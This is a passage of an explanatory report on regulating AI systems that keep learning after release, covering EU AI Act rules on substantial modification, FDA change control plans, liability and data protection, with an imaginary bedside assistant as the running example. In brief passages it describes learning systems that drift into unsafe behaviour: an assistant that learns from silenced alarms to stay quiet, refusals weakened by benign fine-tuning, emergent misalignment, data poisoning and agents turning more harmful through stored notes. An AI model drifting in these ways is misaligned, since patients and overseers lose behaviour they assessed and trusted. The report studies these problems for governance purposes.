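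In other sequences, the signals should conflict. A patient could say "I'm fine" while their oxygen level falls and the camera shows laboured breathing. One nurse could silence a true alarm and then adjust the oxygen, while another silences a false alarm and leaves. Visitors could repeatedly tell the assistant that the alarm is broken, or a television could play a conversation that resembles an instruction. The test should also include long quiet periods, because the assistant has to recognise an emergency it has not encountered for months.

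Simulated staff must react to what the assistant does. If it raises fewer alarms, nurses may visit less often, which changes what the camera captures and what feedback the assistant receives. Recorded hospital data can't provide these reactions, because the people in a recording do the same thing whatever the assistant does.

After each simulated day, evaluators could copy the assistant, switch off learning in the copy, and play the same set of emergencies and harmless events to every copy. They should keep some events back for a final test. They would have to run the events at normal speed and count late calls as misses, because an update that improves accuracy could also slow the response.

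Computing time limits how long a period the sandbox can simulate. If the assistant processed its input as fast as the uncompressed MiniCPM-o 4.5 did on a consumer graphics card, a simulated week would take about 45 hours and a simulated year about 99 days, not counting time for learning or tests. More computers could run more trajectories at once but would not shorten any of them, because each day's learning depends on the day before.

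Some sequences can't be tested in any such sandbox. Hospitals can't withhold help from real patients to record what happens when the assistant stays silent, and existing recordings mostly show patients who are being treated. A simulator can estimate how an untreated patient would deteriorate, but it may misrepresent how breathing, speech and sensor readings are linked in the rare cases that matter most. It also can't reliably reproduce how staff come to trust or resent a device over a year, a sensor that the hospital has not yet bought, or an attack that nobody has thought of.

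## When a changed system counts as a new one in law

Suppose a hospital approves the imaginary bedside assistant in January, and by June it has learned from hundreds of patients. If the January tests can't establish how it behaves in June, the law needs a rule for when the hospital is using a system that nobody has assessed. Lawmakers could treat the assistant as new when its weights, behaviour, purpose or risk change.

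### Four tests of identity

A test based on whether the weights have changed is the easiest to apply, because a computer can compare two files in seconds. But it would make Cursor's coding model a new system up to 1,750 times a year. It would also treat the rescaled networks that Bakman and colleagues describe as different systems, even though they give the same answer to every question. And it would not count agents as new systems when they carry out more harmful tasks after storing experience, because their weights never change.

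A test based on behaviour is closer to what patients care about, but it needs a fixed baseline because many small changes can add up. The test also applies to improvements, which are the reason for letting a system learn.

A change of purpose is rare and usually easy to recognise, and it can make earlier tests irrelevant. Risk is what the assessment exists to control, but it is the hardest of the four to measure, especially when the harm is rare. The tests disagree even on simple cases:

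| What happens to the assistant | New weights? | New behaviour? | New purpose? | New risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers rescale its layers without changing any answer | Yes | No | No | Not until it learns again |
| It stores a note that a patient's alarms are "usually nothing" | No | Yes | No | Higher |
| A training step helps it understand a patient's slurred speech | Yes | Yes | No | Probably lower |
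| The hospital starts using it to decide who can go home | No | No | Yes | Higher |

### Substantial modification in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act combines the tests of purpose and risk, then exempts changes the maker planned. Its strictest rules cover high-risk systems, which include AI in certain regulated products and AI for listed sensitive uses. The provider, usually the company that sells the system, must show in a conformity assessment that it meets requirements such as accuracy, human oversight and record-keeping. A deployer is an organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital.

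Article 3(23), as it stands in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the initial assessment did not foresee or plan and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. If F means that the assessment foresaw the change, C that it affects compliance and P that it alters the purpose, a modification is substantial when

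not F, and (C or P)

The grammar leaves some doubt about whether a foreseen change of purpose would count as substantial. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) treats every change to the assessed purpose as substantial, and the European Commission's *Recital 128* supports that reading. The recital also includes any change that "may affect" compliance, which is a lower threshold than the article sets. Recitals guide interpretation but do not override the articles.

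The purpose test is a weak check on learning systems because Article 3(12) defines intended purpose as the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. If patients keep asking the bedside assistant about their medicines and it gradually learns to advise on doses, its function changes even though the provider's documents stay the same. On a literal reading, the changed system could then count as new only under the compliance test.

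Under Article 43 of the EU AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, even if it stays with the same deployer. For systems that continue to learn, changes to the system and its performance do not count as substantial modifications if the provider had already determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation.

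How much the exception permits depends on how precisely a provider must describe the changes. A provider can't list thousands of future updates individually, but a plan that said only "the assistant will learn from nurses" would exempt almost anything. Ferrario and Hatherley read the exception as covering a defined range of changes, with the provider specifying which updates are permitted and how performance is expected to shift. This reading seems right because the exception mentions performance and the recital adds that the assessment must have covered the changes. US medical device regulators use a similar idea, the predetermined change control plan.

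For the bedside assistant, an adequate plan might allow updates from confirmed staff corrections as long as the miss rate on a fixed set of emergencies stays below 1%. An update that raised the rate to 1.2% would fall outside the plan. Learning from silenced alarms would also fall outside it, whatever the effect on the miss rate, but would be a substantial modification only if it also affected the assistant's compliance or purpose.

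### Whether small updates add up

Article 3(23) refers to "a change" and does not state whether a series of small updates counts as a single change. If an assessor compared each update only with the version just before it, a slow decline might never count as a substantial modification. It is better to compare the current system with the version that passed assessment, because the system must still meet the requirements. In the earlier example, where each update could raise the miss rate by 0.01 points, the 71st update might then be a substantial modification, although it is no larger than the others.

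This works only if someone measures the total. It also works better for numerical limits than for requirements such as effective human oversight, which could weaken over months without a clear moment of failure.

The provider is usually the first to judge whether a changed system counts as a new one. Article 17 requires it to have procedures for managing modifications. For most of the listed sensitive uses, the provider also carries out the conformity assessment itself. A company that updates its product every few hours therefore has to decide which updates require it to repeat the assessment. Regulators can check afterwards, but they may not know that there is anything to check.

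### Feedback loops and monitoring

Article 15(4) specifically covers high-risk systems that keep learning. Developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and must address any feedback loops that remain. The bedside assistant that learned from silenced alarms to stay quiet is an example of such a loop, and keeping the original alarm rule active would be one way to comply.

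The duty does not cover drift without such a loop, as when harmless training data weakens a model's refusals. Article 15(5) requires protection, where appropriate, against data poisoning, but ordinary conversations do not count as poisoning. Where drift involves neither a loop nor an attacker, the Act relies on its general requirements for accuracy and robustness, and on monitoring.

Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to run a post-market monitoring system. The Act defines this as collecting and reviewing experience from use in order to identify any need for immediate corrective or preventive action. Article 26 requires deployers, such as hospitals, to monitor the system according to its instructions. If a deployer has reason to think that normal use may create a serious risk, it must suspend the system and inform the provider and the authorities.

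These duties cover some changes that fall outside the definition of substantial modification. A change made under a plan approved in advance does not require a new assessment. But if the system no longer complies, Article 20 requires the provider to correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, whether or not the change was in the plan.

### What applies in December 2026

Most of these duties do not yet apply, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main rules for high-risk systems when it entered into force on 27 July 2026. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* (2026) notes that the regulation did not suspend duties that already applied, such as those on general-purpose models.

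| Rule | Start date | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions, including substantial modification | 2 February 2025 | In force, but they impose no duties by themselves |
| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | In force |
| New assessment after substantial modification; post-market monitoring | 2 August 2026 | Formally in force, but dependent on high-risk rules that are not |
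| Feedback loops, accuracy and deployers' duties, for listed sensitive uses | 2 December 2027 | Not yet in force |
| The same duties, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 | Not yet in force |

The third row is odd because of the postponement. The Omnibus did not delay Articles 43 and 72, but they concern only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk do not yet apply. The bedside assistant would probably fall in the last row, because it would be a medical device that needs outside assessment. Existing medical device law would govern it in the meantime.

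High-risk systems already on the market may stay outside the Act for longer, because Article 111(2) applies the Act to them only if their designs change significantly after the relevant start date. If a company sells a learning assistant in July 2028 and the assistant later changes its weights every night, as designed, the company could argue that only the behaviour has changed, not the design. A regulator could reply that the learned weights are part of the design. The Omnibus does not settle this question, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

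By August 2027, the Commission must specify where equivalent rules for particular products, such as medical devices, can replace parts of the Act, and it may limit Article 15, among others. By 2 September 2027, it must publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template. The Omnibus also creates a separate code for assessment bodies that handle AI systems that "learn from their environment", so assessors will have to show competence in such systems.

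### Triggers for general-purpose models

A different test applies to general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task and which other companies build into their products. A company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties when the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. As an indicator, the Commission uses the modification's training compute (the number of arithmetic operations in training), with a threshold of one-third of the compute used to train the original model.

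If the company can't know or estimate the original figure, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* gives fallback thresholds of one-third of 10²³ operations, or one-third of 10²⁵ for models with systemic risk. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes it as exceptional for a modifier to become a provider. A modifier that does become one has duties only for the modification.

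The threshold does not apply to the original developer. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that a developer's own later changes are part of the same model's lifecycle and never create a new model. The same training run could therefore make an outside company a provider without creating a new model when the original developer does it. The original developer's duties still continue throughout the model's life.

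For outside companies, the result depends on whether small updates are counted together. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the guidelines leave this open. Suppose a developer trained a model on 10 trillion tokens, and another company updates all its weights on 2 billion tokens every five hours. If each token takes the same amount of computation, one update uses 0.02% of the original compute. Each update is far below the threshold, but if they are counted together, they pass it after 1,667 updates, or about 347 days.

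Even a cumulative count would be a poor guide to safety. Betley and colleagues produced broad misalignment with 6,000 training examples. At 500 tokens each, that would be 3 million tokens, or 0.00003% of the training in this example. An agent that learns through stored notes uses no training compute. The threshold is better suited to its other purpose of sparing small companies a provider's paperwork when they fine-tune a model.

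California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes the developer's later fine-tuning, so small updates can eventually bring a model under the law. The developer of a covered model must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. The law does not define "substantially modified", but it requires large developers to explain how they apply the phrase. A developer making small updates might never have to report again if it compared each release with the previous one, but it would eventually have to if it compared each release with the last version it reported on.

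Companies' own safety policies have used triggers that better account for small changes adding up. Anthropic's October 2024 policy measured change from the last model to receive a full assessment. It called for a new assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that also counts better training methods, or after six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements. Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Both companies have since revised their policies. A time limit is still a sensible trigger for a learning system because it applies however small the updates are, but at one update every five hours, three months would allow more than 400 updates between tests.

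These policies mainly concern dangerous capabilities, such as helping to build weapons. A model that keeps the same capabilities but refuses less often could pass their tests. In *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI trace the difficulty to an assumption that training largely fixes what a model can do. They warn that a continually learning model could become unsafe through poisoning or by accidentally unlearning its safety training. They would keep rules for models and add rules for the systems built on them, the companies that supply them and the cloud services that run them.

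### Update opacity

A lawful change can still leave users unable to rely on the system as they did before. Ferrario and Hatherley call this update opacity. It occurs when expert users can't tell why the current version gives a different output than an earlier version did for the same input. Explaining only the current output does not solve the problem, because users need to know what changed between versions.

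A user may be unable to act on information about a change to the system for three reasons. The developer may not have recorded the change in a usable form. The record may be in a document the user can't reach in time. Or the user may have the information but be unable to apply it, as when a nurse learns that a training step has shifted a neural network's weights.

Ferrario and Hatherley's main example is a hypothetical system for emergency stroke care. It combines brain scans with details such as the patient's age and the time since symptoms began, then recommends treating the patient on site, transferring them to a specialist centre or monitoring them. After eight months, new scanner software changes the images slightly, so the provider retrains the model on recent cases. Overall accuracy improves a little, but the system now recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients, and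 borderline cases change category more often than before. These changes don't require a new conformity assessment, even though they leave doctors with an outdated sense of when to trust the system.

The proposed remedy has two limits. Crossing the outer one means that the system no longer functions as its assessment required, so the provider must escalate the matter. The inner one determines when to tell users about a permitted change. Let m(t) be a list of measurements at time t, such as accuracy and the rate of each recommendation. The provider notifies users of an update at time tᵢ if

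Δ(m(t₀), m(tᵢ)) > ε

where t₀ is the time of release, Δ measures the difference between the two lists and ε is the inner limit.

Suppose the bedside assistant starts by calling a nurse for 60% of borderline readings, each update lowers this by 0.5 points, and nothing else changes. With a limit of 5 points, the 11th update triggers a notice because the total change has reached 5.5 points. A rule that compared each version only with the previous one would never trigger a notice. Measuring from a fixed starting point therefore detects changes that build up through small updates, at least for the quantities on the list.

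Choosing those quantities is harder. A list that contained only overall accuracy would miss the change for elderly stroke patients, just as average scores hid newly failed scenarios in the ContinualDrive benchmark. The baseline is also a problem if it stays fixed, because once the total change passes the limit, every later update triggers another notice until the behaviour moves back within the limit. With updates every five hours, staff would soon ignore the notices, as they ignore alarms. Resetting the baseline after each acknowledged notice would help users, and the provider could keep the original for its own safety checks.

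Ferrario and Hatherley suggest a short banner in the software that staff already use, with a fuller record for auditors. The banner could warn, for example, that recommendations for patients over 75 may differ from before. They have not tested this with users, and in their example, engineers retrain the system. Separate learning at each bed would be harder to handle, because a nurse with six patients might face six assistants that respond differently to the same reading, and a banner for each might not help much.

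The stroke example also shows how an update can leave no one responsible. Four days after the update, a junior doctor who does not know about it keeps a patient under observation when they should have gone to the specialist centre, and the patient gets worse. The provider can show that the system stayed within its assessed limits, and the hospital can show that it trained its staff when the system arrived, but neither can show that the doctor knew what had changed. A notice that the hospital had to acknowledge would leave a record, though it could also let a provider shift blame to a doctor who had ten seconds to read it.

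### Who answers for what a system learned

AI developers currently know the most about their models and control what they can do, which makes them an obvious target for regulation. Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, argues that learning in use would separate expertise from control, because users could change a model permanently but few could test it or understand the risks. Developers would be harder to hold liable because they would have less control, but shifting liability to users would put the burden on people less able to prevent the harm.

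He gives an example from insurance. A developer takes effective precautions against racial discrimination in its model, and a software company retrains the model for insurers. An insurance agent then uses the product over time and unintentionally teaches it to discriminate illegally against clients. The agent's use caused the change, but the software company created a product for a field with known risks of discrimination, and the developer supplied a model that could change in this way.

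Making the agent liable would encourage careful use, but the agent may have no way to notice the problem. Suppose the product used to recommend refusing 10% of applicants from every group and now recommends refusing 15% from one. An agent with 50 applicants from that group would see, on average, seven or eight refusals instead of five. Even at the old 10% rate, eight or more would occur by chance about one time in eight. Liability makes more sense if the agent deliberately trained the product to discriminate or ignored a clear warning. Even then, Wilf-Townsend notes, such users may be hard to detect or unable to pay.

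The developer can examine the weights and limit how far later training moves them. It may be the only party able to find the hidden fragility that Bakman and colleagues describe. But it may know little about insurance law, and it can't foresee every product others will build. If it were liable for everything its models learned anywhere, it might forbid learning or supply only large customers it could supervise.

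In this example, the software company seems the best choice. It knows the industry, it chose to let the product learn from agents, and it can test each agent's copy. It could run 10,000 pairs of made-up applications that differ only in details associated with race, which no agent could do with real clients. It would still need help from the developer, and a small company might not be able to pay for a large harm. Close monitoring of each copy could also expose clients' private information, a risk Wilf-Townsend raises.

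This reasoning favours assigning liability to whoever controls the learning process, instead of to a fixed place in the supply chain. Cursor runs the whole training loop for its coding model, so it should be liable for what the model learns. Someone who downloads an open model and trains it at home has most of the control over that model. Wilf-Townsend observes that rules aimed at companies, instead of models, could also become less effective if important changes happen after release. This is a much greater problem for the home user's model than for Cursor's, because every change to Cursor's model goes through the company.

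The AI Act partly follows this approach. Under Article 25, anyone who makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system becomes its provider if the system remains high-risk. The original provider then loses that role for the modified system but must normally share documentation and known weaknesses and provide technical access. The article fits a company that deliberately retrains a product. It is much less clear how it applies to a hospital whose nurses correct the bedside assistant as they work, because the provider's software turned those corrections into a change. Treating the hospital as the new provider would give it duties it could not carry out.

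The Act sets duties and penalties, but compensation comes mainly from other law. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, makes manufacturers liable for defective software without proof of fault. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning when deciding whether it was defective, and a manufacturer can remain liable for defects that arise after sale from software or updates under its control. A patient injured because the bedside assistant had learned to stay quiet could therefore have a claim against its manufacturer. The directive would not help the insurance clients, because it covers injury, damaged property and lost data but not discrimination. They would have to claim under anti-discrimination law, possibly against the insurer or the agent.

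## How regulators approve changes in advance

In pre-approved change, a regulator reviews a product together with a plan for changing it, and the maker may then carry out the planned changes without seeking approval again. The EU AI Act's exemption for changes fixed at the initial assessment uses the same idea, but US medical device regulation has developed it in much more detail.

Regulators can instead require a locked product, which stays exactly as they assessed it. They can also require a new approval for each version, but then the product can improve only as fast as they can review it. That would be impractical for a product that changes as often as Cursor's model. Or they can allow unrestricted learning, without requiring anyone outside the company to check the changes.

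Suppose an update u would put a system into a new state z′. A plan defines a set A of permitted updates and a list of tests g₁, …, gₙ, each with a minimum score cᵢ. The maker may release the update if

u ∈ A, and gᵢ(z′) ≥ cᵢ for every i

The set A of permitted updates is empty for a locked product and contains every possible update under unrestricted learning, which also has no tests. A plan needs to require both that an update is in A and that it passes the tests, because an update could pass every test and still be of a kind that the regulator never considered.

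### The US plan for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed predetermined change control plans for AI devices in 2019, and Congress gave them a legal basis in December 2022. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that a plan for AI software have three parts, and the current version, reissued in August 2025, recommends the same three. The guidance is not binding, and makers don't have to submit a plan.

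Without a plan, a maker must generally return to the FDA before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Once the FDA has authorised a plan for such changes, the maker can carry them out without a new submission. Smaller changes don't need a submission, so they don't belong in a plan.

The description of modifications lists each planned change and its expected effect on the device's performance. The FDA recommends including only a few specific changes that the maker can test. A maker might plan to improve accuracy by retraining on more data of the same type, to accept images from another brand of scanner, or to improve results for a group of patients the device already serves. The device must keep its intended use.

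In the modification protocol, the maker explains how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update. Developers should have no access to the test data while they work on the model. The FDA also recommends comparing each new version with the original device and the previous version. If an update fails its tests because of the planned change itself, the maker should record the failure and withhold the update.

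The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, first on its own and then in combination with the others. It also explains how the tests in the protocol will control those risks.

A maker that departs from its plan generally breaks the law on selling medical devices, and the FDA can seize the products or seek a court order. Changing the plan itself usually requires a new submission.

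The law also restricts which version of an existing device a new product can be compared with. Many companies bring a device to the US market by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has changed under a plan, the company must use the version from before those changes, unless the FDA has since cleared the changed version in a later submission. This makes it harder for small, unreviewed changes to accumulate from one company's product to the next.

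### Two hypothetical cases from the FDA

One of the FDA's examples closely resembles the bedside assistant. Software in an intensive care unit analyses heart signals, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. Its plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the model to reduce false alarms. The manufacturer can release the retrained model without a new submission if the model raises fewer false alarms and the share of real emergencies it detects stays within a set margin of the original device's.

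In a variation on this case, the retrained model detects emergencies as well as it did before and can now also predict them. The manufacturer needs a new submission to advertise this ability, because the plan contained no method for testing predictions.

A plan can also fail to cover an update that it describes. In another example, the manufacturer of software that recommends ventilator settings plans to retrain it for patients with a particular condition, but then has to use a different method for deciding which answers count as correct. The plan does not include that method, so the update has to go back to the FDA. This strictness makes sense, because a model's test score means little if the manufacturer can change what counts as correct after training.

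### Automatic and local updates

A plan may include updates that software makes automatically, which the FDA also calls continuous learning. StarFish Medical, a consultancy, reports that the 2025 version still allows them. The guidance allows schedules ranging from yearly updates to continuous adaptation during use. However, the FDA considers automatic updates more complex and will judge them case by case. It suggests that makers set clear limits on how far these updates can go. At a webinar in January 2025, transcribed in FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), officials strongly encouraged makers to discuss automatic updates with the agency before applying.

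Updates may also differ between hospitals or patients if the plan explains which local conditions justify the difference. Patient-specific learning is harder to test because a four-day hospital stay provides little data for training and even less for a separate test. A maker would probably have to show that its learning method worked for many earlier patients, then run automatic checks on each new result.

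It is unclear how many devices have a plan. PR Urgent's *New FDA Data Requirements for AI-Enabled SaMD* (2026), a company's press release, reports that the FDA had authorised 1,451 AI-enabled devices by the end of 2025, including 295 that year. This total covers devices with and without plans, so it is only an upper limit. Some plans have gone through review, since one participant in the webinar described revising hers with FDA staff.

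There is no clear public example of an authorised device that learns continuously in use. The FDA's examples are all hypothetical, and in those that involve retraining, the manufacturer retrains and tests the model before release. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 300 studies, mostly of AI agents for medical imaging, and describes improvement through clinical use as an aspiration rather than a solved problem. This evidence is indirect, because a survey of research could miss a commercial product. But the FDA recommends that manufacturers describe planned changes in public summaries, so a continuously learning device would be hard to keep secret.

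The bedside assistant would raise further questions because it produces free-form speech. At the webinar, an FDA official said that the guidance applies to generative AI but contains no specific recommendations for it. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked the public how to assess generative devices before release and monitor them afterwards. RAPS's *GenAI*, an article from a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports that the request drew more than 500 comments with widely differing advice. Other countries may also adopt such plans. RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports that an international forum of device regulators has finalised a document on how its members could do so.

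### Which updates a plan can specify

Some kinds of learning are much easier to describe in advance than others. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) classifies 48 ways of changing a trained model by their mechanism, goal, data, persistence, scope and the type of model they apply to.

Suppose the bedside assistant, which is built on a multimodal language model, trains an adapter on staff corrections each night to reduce false alarms. The training improves performance on an existing task by permanently changing weights, but only those in the adapter, which can be removed.

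This classification helps show what a plan could fix in advance, but whether an update needs approval also depends on the product's use and risks. If an update has only a few possible results, the plan can list them all. For example, an alarm threshold limited to whole percentages from 88% to 92% has five settings, and the maker can test each one before release. An adapter with 90 million weights has far too many possible settings to list, so its plan has to specify the training data, the method and the tests that every new version must pass.

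| Update to the bedside assistant | Relevant category | What a plan could fix in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusting an alarm threshold | Calibration | Every permitted setting |
| Retraining an adapter each month | Scheduled, permanent | Data, method and tests |
| Writing notes about a patient | Added context | Format, number and lifetime of notes, but not their content |
| Adapting to a noisy camera, with regular resets | Test-time adaptation, temporary | The update rule and the time between resets |
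| Adapting to a noisy camera without resets | Cumulative, unbounded | The update rule, but not where it leads |
| Learning to advise on doses | New capability | Very little without separate evidence |

Whether changes persist matters most for a system that learns continuously. Afdideh and colleagues distinguish between bounded and unbounded cumulative changes. Without a bound, the system can move steadily away from its tested behaviour even if every update follows the approved rule. A maker can bound the changes by resetting the system or by blocking any update that moves a test score too far from the original device's score. Blocking updates this way limits changes only in the behaviour that the tests measure.

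A plan also has to specify the goal of an update. Afdideh and colleagues group a change in the training objective with other weight updates, but they consider it highly consequential for regulation. Cursor made such a change when it rewrote Composer's reward. If the bedside assistant's plan permitted "monthly adapter training" without specifying the goal, engineers could start rewarding the assistant for raising fewer alarms and still comply with the plan.

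The taxonomy leaves out controls around the model, such as output filters and human review. A plan needs to list these separately, because removing a filter can change what a patient hears even if the model stays the same.

### A change plan for the bedside assistant

A short plan for the imaginary assistant could allow two changes. The assistant may adjust the oxygen level at which it calls a nurse for a particular patient, and the manufacturer may retrain an adapter that helps the assistant understand speech. The rest of the system stays fixed. All the figures are invented.

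| | Oxygen alarm threshold | Speech adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted change | From the default of 92% down to 88%, in whole points | New weights for one adapter on the speech encoder |
| Release | Automatic, for one patient at a time, with a return to 92% when the patient leaves | To all beds, at most once a month, after an engineer approves it |
| Learning data | Corrections from staff whose identity the system has confirmed, but not silenced alarms | Recordings from at least five hospitals, with transcripts checked by two people |
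| Sensor test | At each setting, fewer than 1% of emergencies missed among patients with a matching oxygen target | No change in calls that depend only on sensors |
| Speech test | At least 99% of spoken corrections applied to the right patient | At least as many requests understood as by the original and latest versions |
| Video test | No increase in missed falls | No increase in missed falls |
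| Patient groups tested separately | Age, sex, skin tone and lung disease | Age, sex, first language and lung disease |
| Deadline | 99% of calls sent within two seconds | 99% of calls sent within two seconds |

The test recordings would come from hospitals that supplied no training data. Skin tone is on the list because pulse oximeters, the clips that measure blood oxygen through the skin, tend to overestimate it in people with darker skin.

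The manufacturer can test all five thresholds before the assistant goes on sale, so this part of the plan remains predictable even though each patient's threshold changes automatically.

The impact assessment would have to consider how the two changes interact. The assistant adjusts its threshold after spoken corrections, so a speech update that made it worse at understanding nurses could also lead it to set the wrong threshold. The manufacturer should repeat the threshold tests after each speech update, even though the rules for changing the threshold have not changed.

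If a new speech adapter fails a test, the manufacturer keeps the old one and has no need to contact the regulator. It would have to return to the regulator before doing any of the following:

- letting the threshold fall below 88%
- learning from remarks by patients or visitors
- adding a new kind of sensor
- changing how it decides whether a transcript is correct
- offering advice on doses

The last item would need review even if the advice appeared as a side effect of a permitted update, because the device's purpose would have changed in practice and the plan includes no test of whether the advice is safe.

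### An update that passes every test

A new version of the speech adapter could meet every requirement in this plan and still harm patients. Suppose the manufacturer retrains the adapter on thousands of new recordings, mostly of people who speak clearly, and then tests the old and new versions on 20,000 spoken requests. The plan doesn't require separate results for people with impaired speech, so the manufacturer never sees the first two rows of this table.

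| Patients | Requests | Understood before | Understood after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear speech | 19,000 | 17,100 (90%) | 17,670 (93%) |
| Impaired speech | 1,000 | 700 (70%) | 500 (50%) |
| All | 20,000 | 17,800 (89.0%) | 18,170 (90.9%) |

The new version understands 370 more requests in total, but 200 fewer from people with impaired speech. The assistant now has only an even chance of understanding a request for help from someone whose speech is slurred after a stroke.

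Testing each listed group separately does not reveal the problem. If s is the share of a group's requests that come from people with impaired speech, the group's accuracy changes by

3(1 − s) − 20s = 3 − 23s

percentage points. This is positive whenever s is below about 13%. If one in ten requests from patients over 75 comes from someone with impaired speech, the result for that age group still improves by 0.7 points. The sensor and video results don't change, the calls go out on time, and the manufacturer can lawfully release the update.

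A careful reviewer might have prevented this. The FDA recommends that makers consider the severity of patients' illnesses and how different characteristics combine, and it asks how they would respond if they discovered a high-risk group after release. Adding impaired speech to the plan would fix this gap, but there will be others. Four age bands, two sexes, five first languages and six diagnoses already make 240 combinations. A test set of 20,000 requests would have an average of 83 for each combination, and far fewer for the rarest.

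A better plan would set a minimum score for groups that depend heavily on the assistant, and would let a hospital keep the old adapter for patients whom it serves better than the new one does. Maintaining two versions costs more, but it is technically simple because the adapters are separate.

### Cars and aircraft

For road vehicles, regulators approve the manufacturer's process for updating software more than the individual updates. UN Regulation No. 156, which took effect in 2021, requires a manufacturer to have a certified system for managing software updates. For each update, the manufacturer must work out whether it affects anything the authorities examined when they approved that type of vehicle. If it does, the manufacturer may need to extend the approval or obtain a new one. The vehicle rules have no direct equivalent of the FDA's list of authorised future changes.

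UN Regulation No. 156 treats an update as a package that brings software to a new version. This suits a driving model that engineers retrain on data from many cars, test and then release, but it is a poor fit for a car that changes its model's weights on the road. The manufacturer must keep records of the relevant software versions and of the data used to check that nobody has altered them. The regulation does not expressly permit or forbid such learning, and other UN rules on automated driving also apply. A manufacturer that wanted its cars to learn individually would have to persuade the approval authority that software without a fixed version could still meet these requirements.

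The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued guidance on machine learning in 2024 that covers models developers train before approval and then freeze, but not models that learn in service. Applicants therefore have no agreed way to show that an aircraft system that learns in flight is safe, although the guidance does not legally ban such systems. Developers can still collect data from flights, retrain the model on the ground and seek approval for the new version where the change requires it. EASA proposed more formal specifications for AI in November 2025, so the details may change.

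The FDA is therefore the only one of these three bodies whose guidance explicitly describes how a product that keeps learning in use can reach the market. An aircraft system and a bedside monitor could use the same learning method and pass similar tests, but only the monitor's maker would know what to put in its application.

### Whether a plan can deal with the unforeseen

One objection to these plans is that they cover only changes the manufacturer foresaw, while much of the value of learning comes from improvements nobody expected. For example, the intensive-care software that began to predict emergencies might save lives through earlier warnings, but patients would have to wait for those warnings while the manufacturer prepared a new submission and the FDA reviewed it.

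Defenders of the plans can reply that this is the plans' purpose. The FDA had evidence that the software could detect an emergency in progress, but none about its predictions. A false prediction could lead staff to give a stable patient unnecessary treatment, so the new ability needs its own tests. This reply is convincing for new uses of a device, because a regulator that approved unforeseen changes in advance would do so without evidence.

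The reply is weaker when a foreseen change has an unforeseen side effect. The speech update did what the plan permitted, but it harmed patients whom nobody had thought to test separately. In a more extreme case, the experiments on emergent misalignment, training on a narrow task changed models' answers to unrelated questions. Under a plan, a side effect goes back to the regulator only if someone notices it. In the FDA's example, the manufacturer noticed the software's new ability and wanted to advertise it, but a less observant manufacturer would have released the same model as a routine update.

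Outsiders may also struggle to tell a plan with loose limits from a careful one. Afdideh and colleagues cite audits that found past and current FDA submissions persistently lacked the technical detail needed to evaluate how reliable a model is and how it has changed.

These problems are more serious when an update can affect more things. Software that can only raise an alarm or stay silent can behave unexpectedly in few ways, and a good set of recorded emergencies will cover most of them. A single round of training can change a language model's reply to any question. For the bedside assistant, it makes sense to use a plan for updates to the threshold and the speech adapter, keep the language model frozen, and ask the regulator to review each new version of that model.

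## What personal data a system may learn from and how it can be erased

Data protection law governs whether the manufacturer may use the recordings to retrain the bedside assistant's speech adapter, and a regulator can approve the retraining plan without deciding that question. Each recording contains somebody's voice and probably something about their health. That person may later want the recording erased, along with whatever the assistant learned from it.

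### Answering, storing and training

Suppose a patient asks the assistant for help getting to the toilet. The assistant has to process the sound to answer. It may also store the recording, and the manufacturer may later train on it. The law treats these as separate acts because they have different purposes and consequences. The assistant can answer without keeping any data for more than a few seconds. If it stores the recording, there is a file that someone could find, leak or delete. Training on the recording makes small changes across many weights, and nobody can identify which changes came from this patient.

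Under COPPA, the US rule on children's online privacy, a service for children under 13 must normally get a parent's consent before it collects a child's voice. It needs no consent for a recording that it uses only to answer the child's request and then deletes immediately. If the company keeps the same recording for training, the exception no longer applies.

These acts don't match the levels of learning exactly. A context that runs for a week on a hospital ward is in practice storage, even though in-context learning looks like part of answering.

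### Why live speech and video are harder than text

A typed message contains mostly what its author chose to write, but a microphone at a hospital bed also picks up the patient in the next bed and a visitor's phone call. A camera that takes one image per second records a visitor within a second of the door opening, before anyone can ask for permission. Walking past a sign on the door would hardly count as consent under the EU's main data protection law, *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), known as the GDPR, which requires a clear affirmative act.

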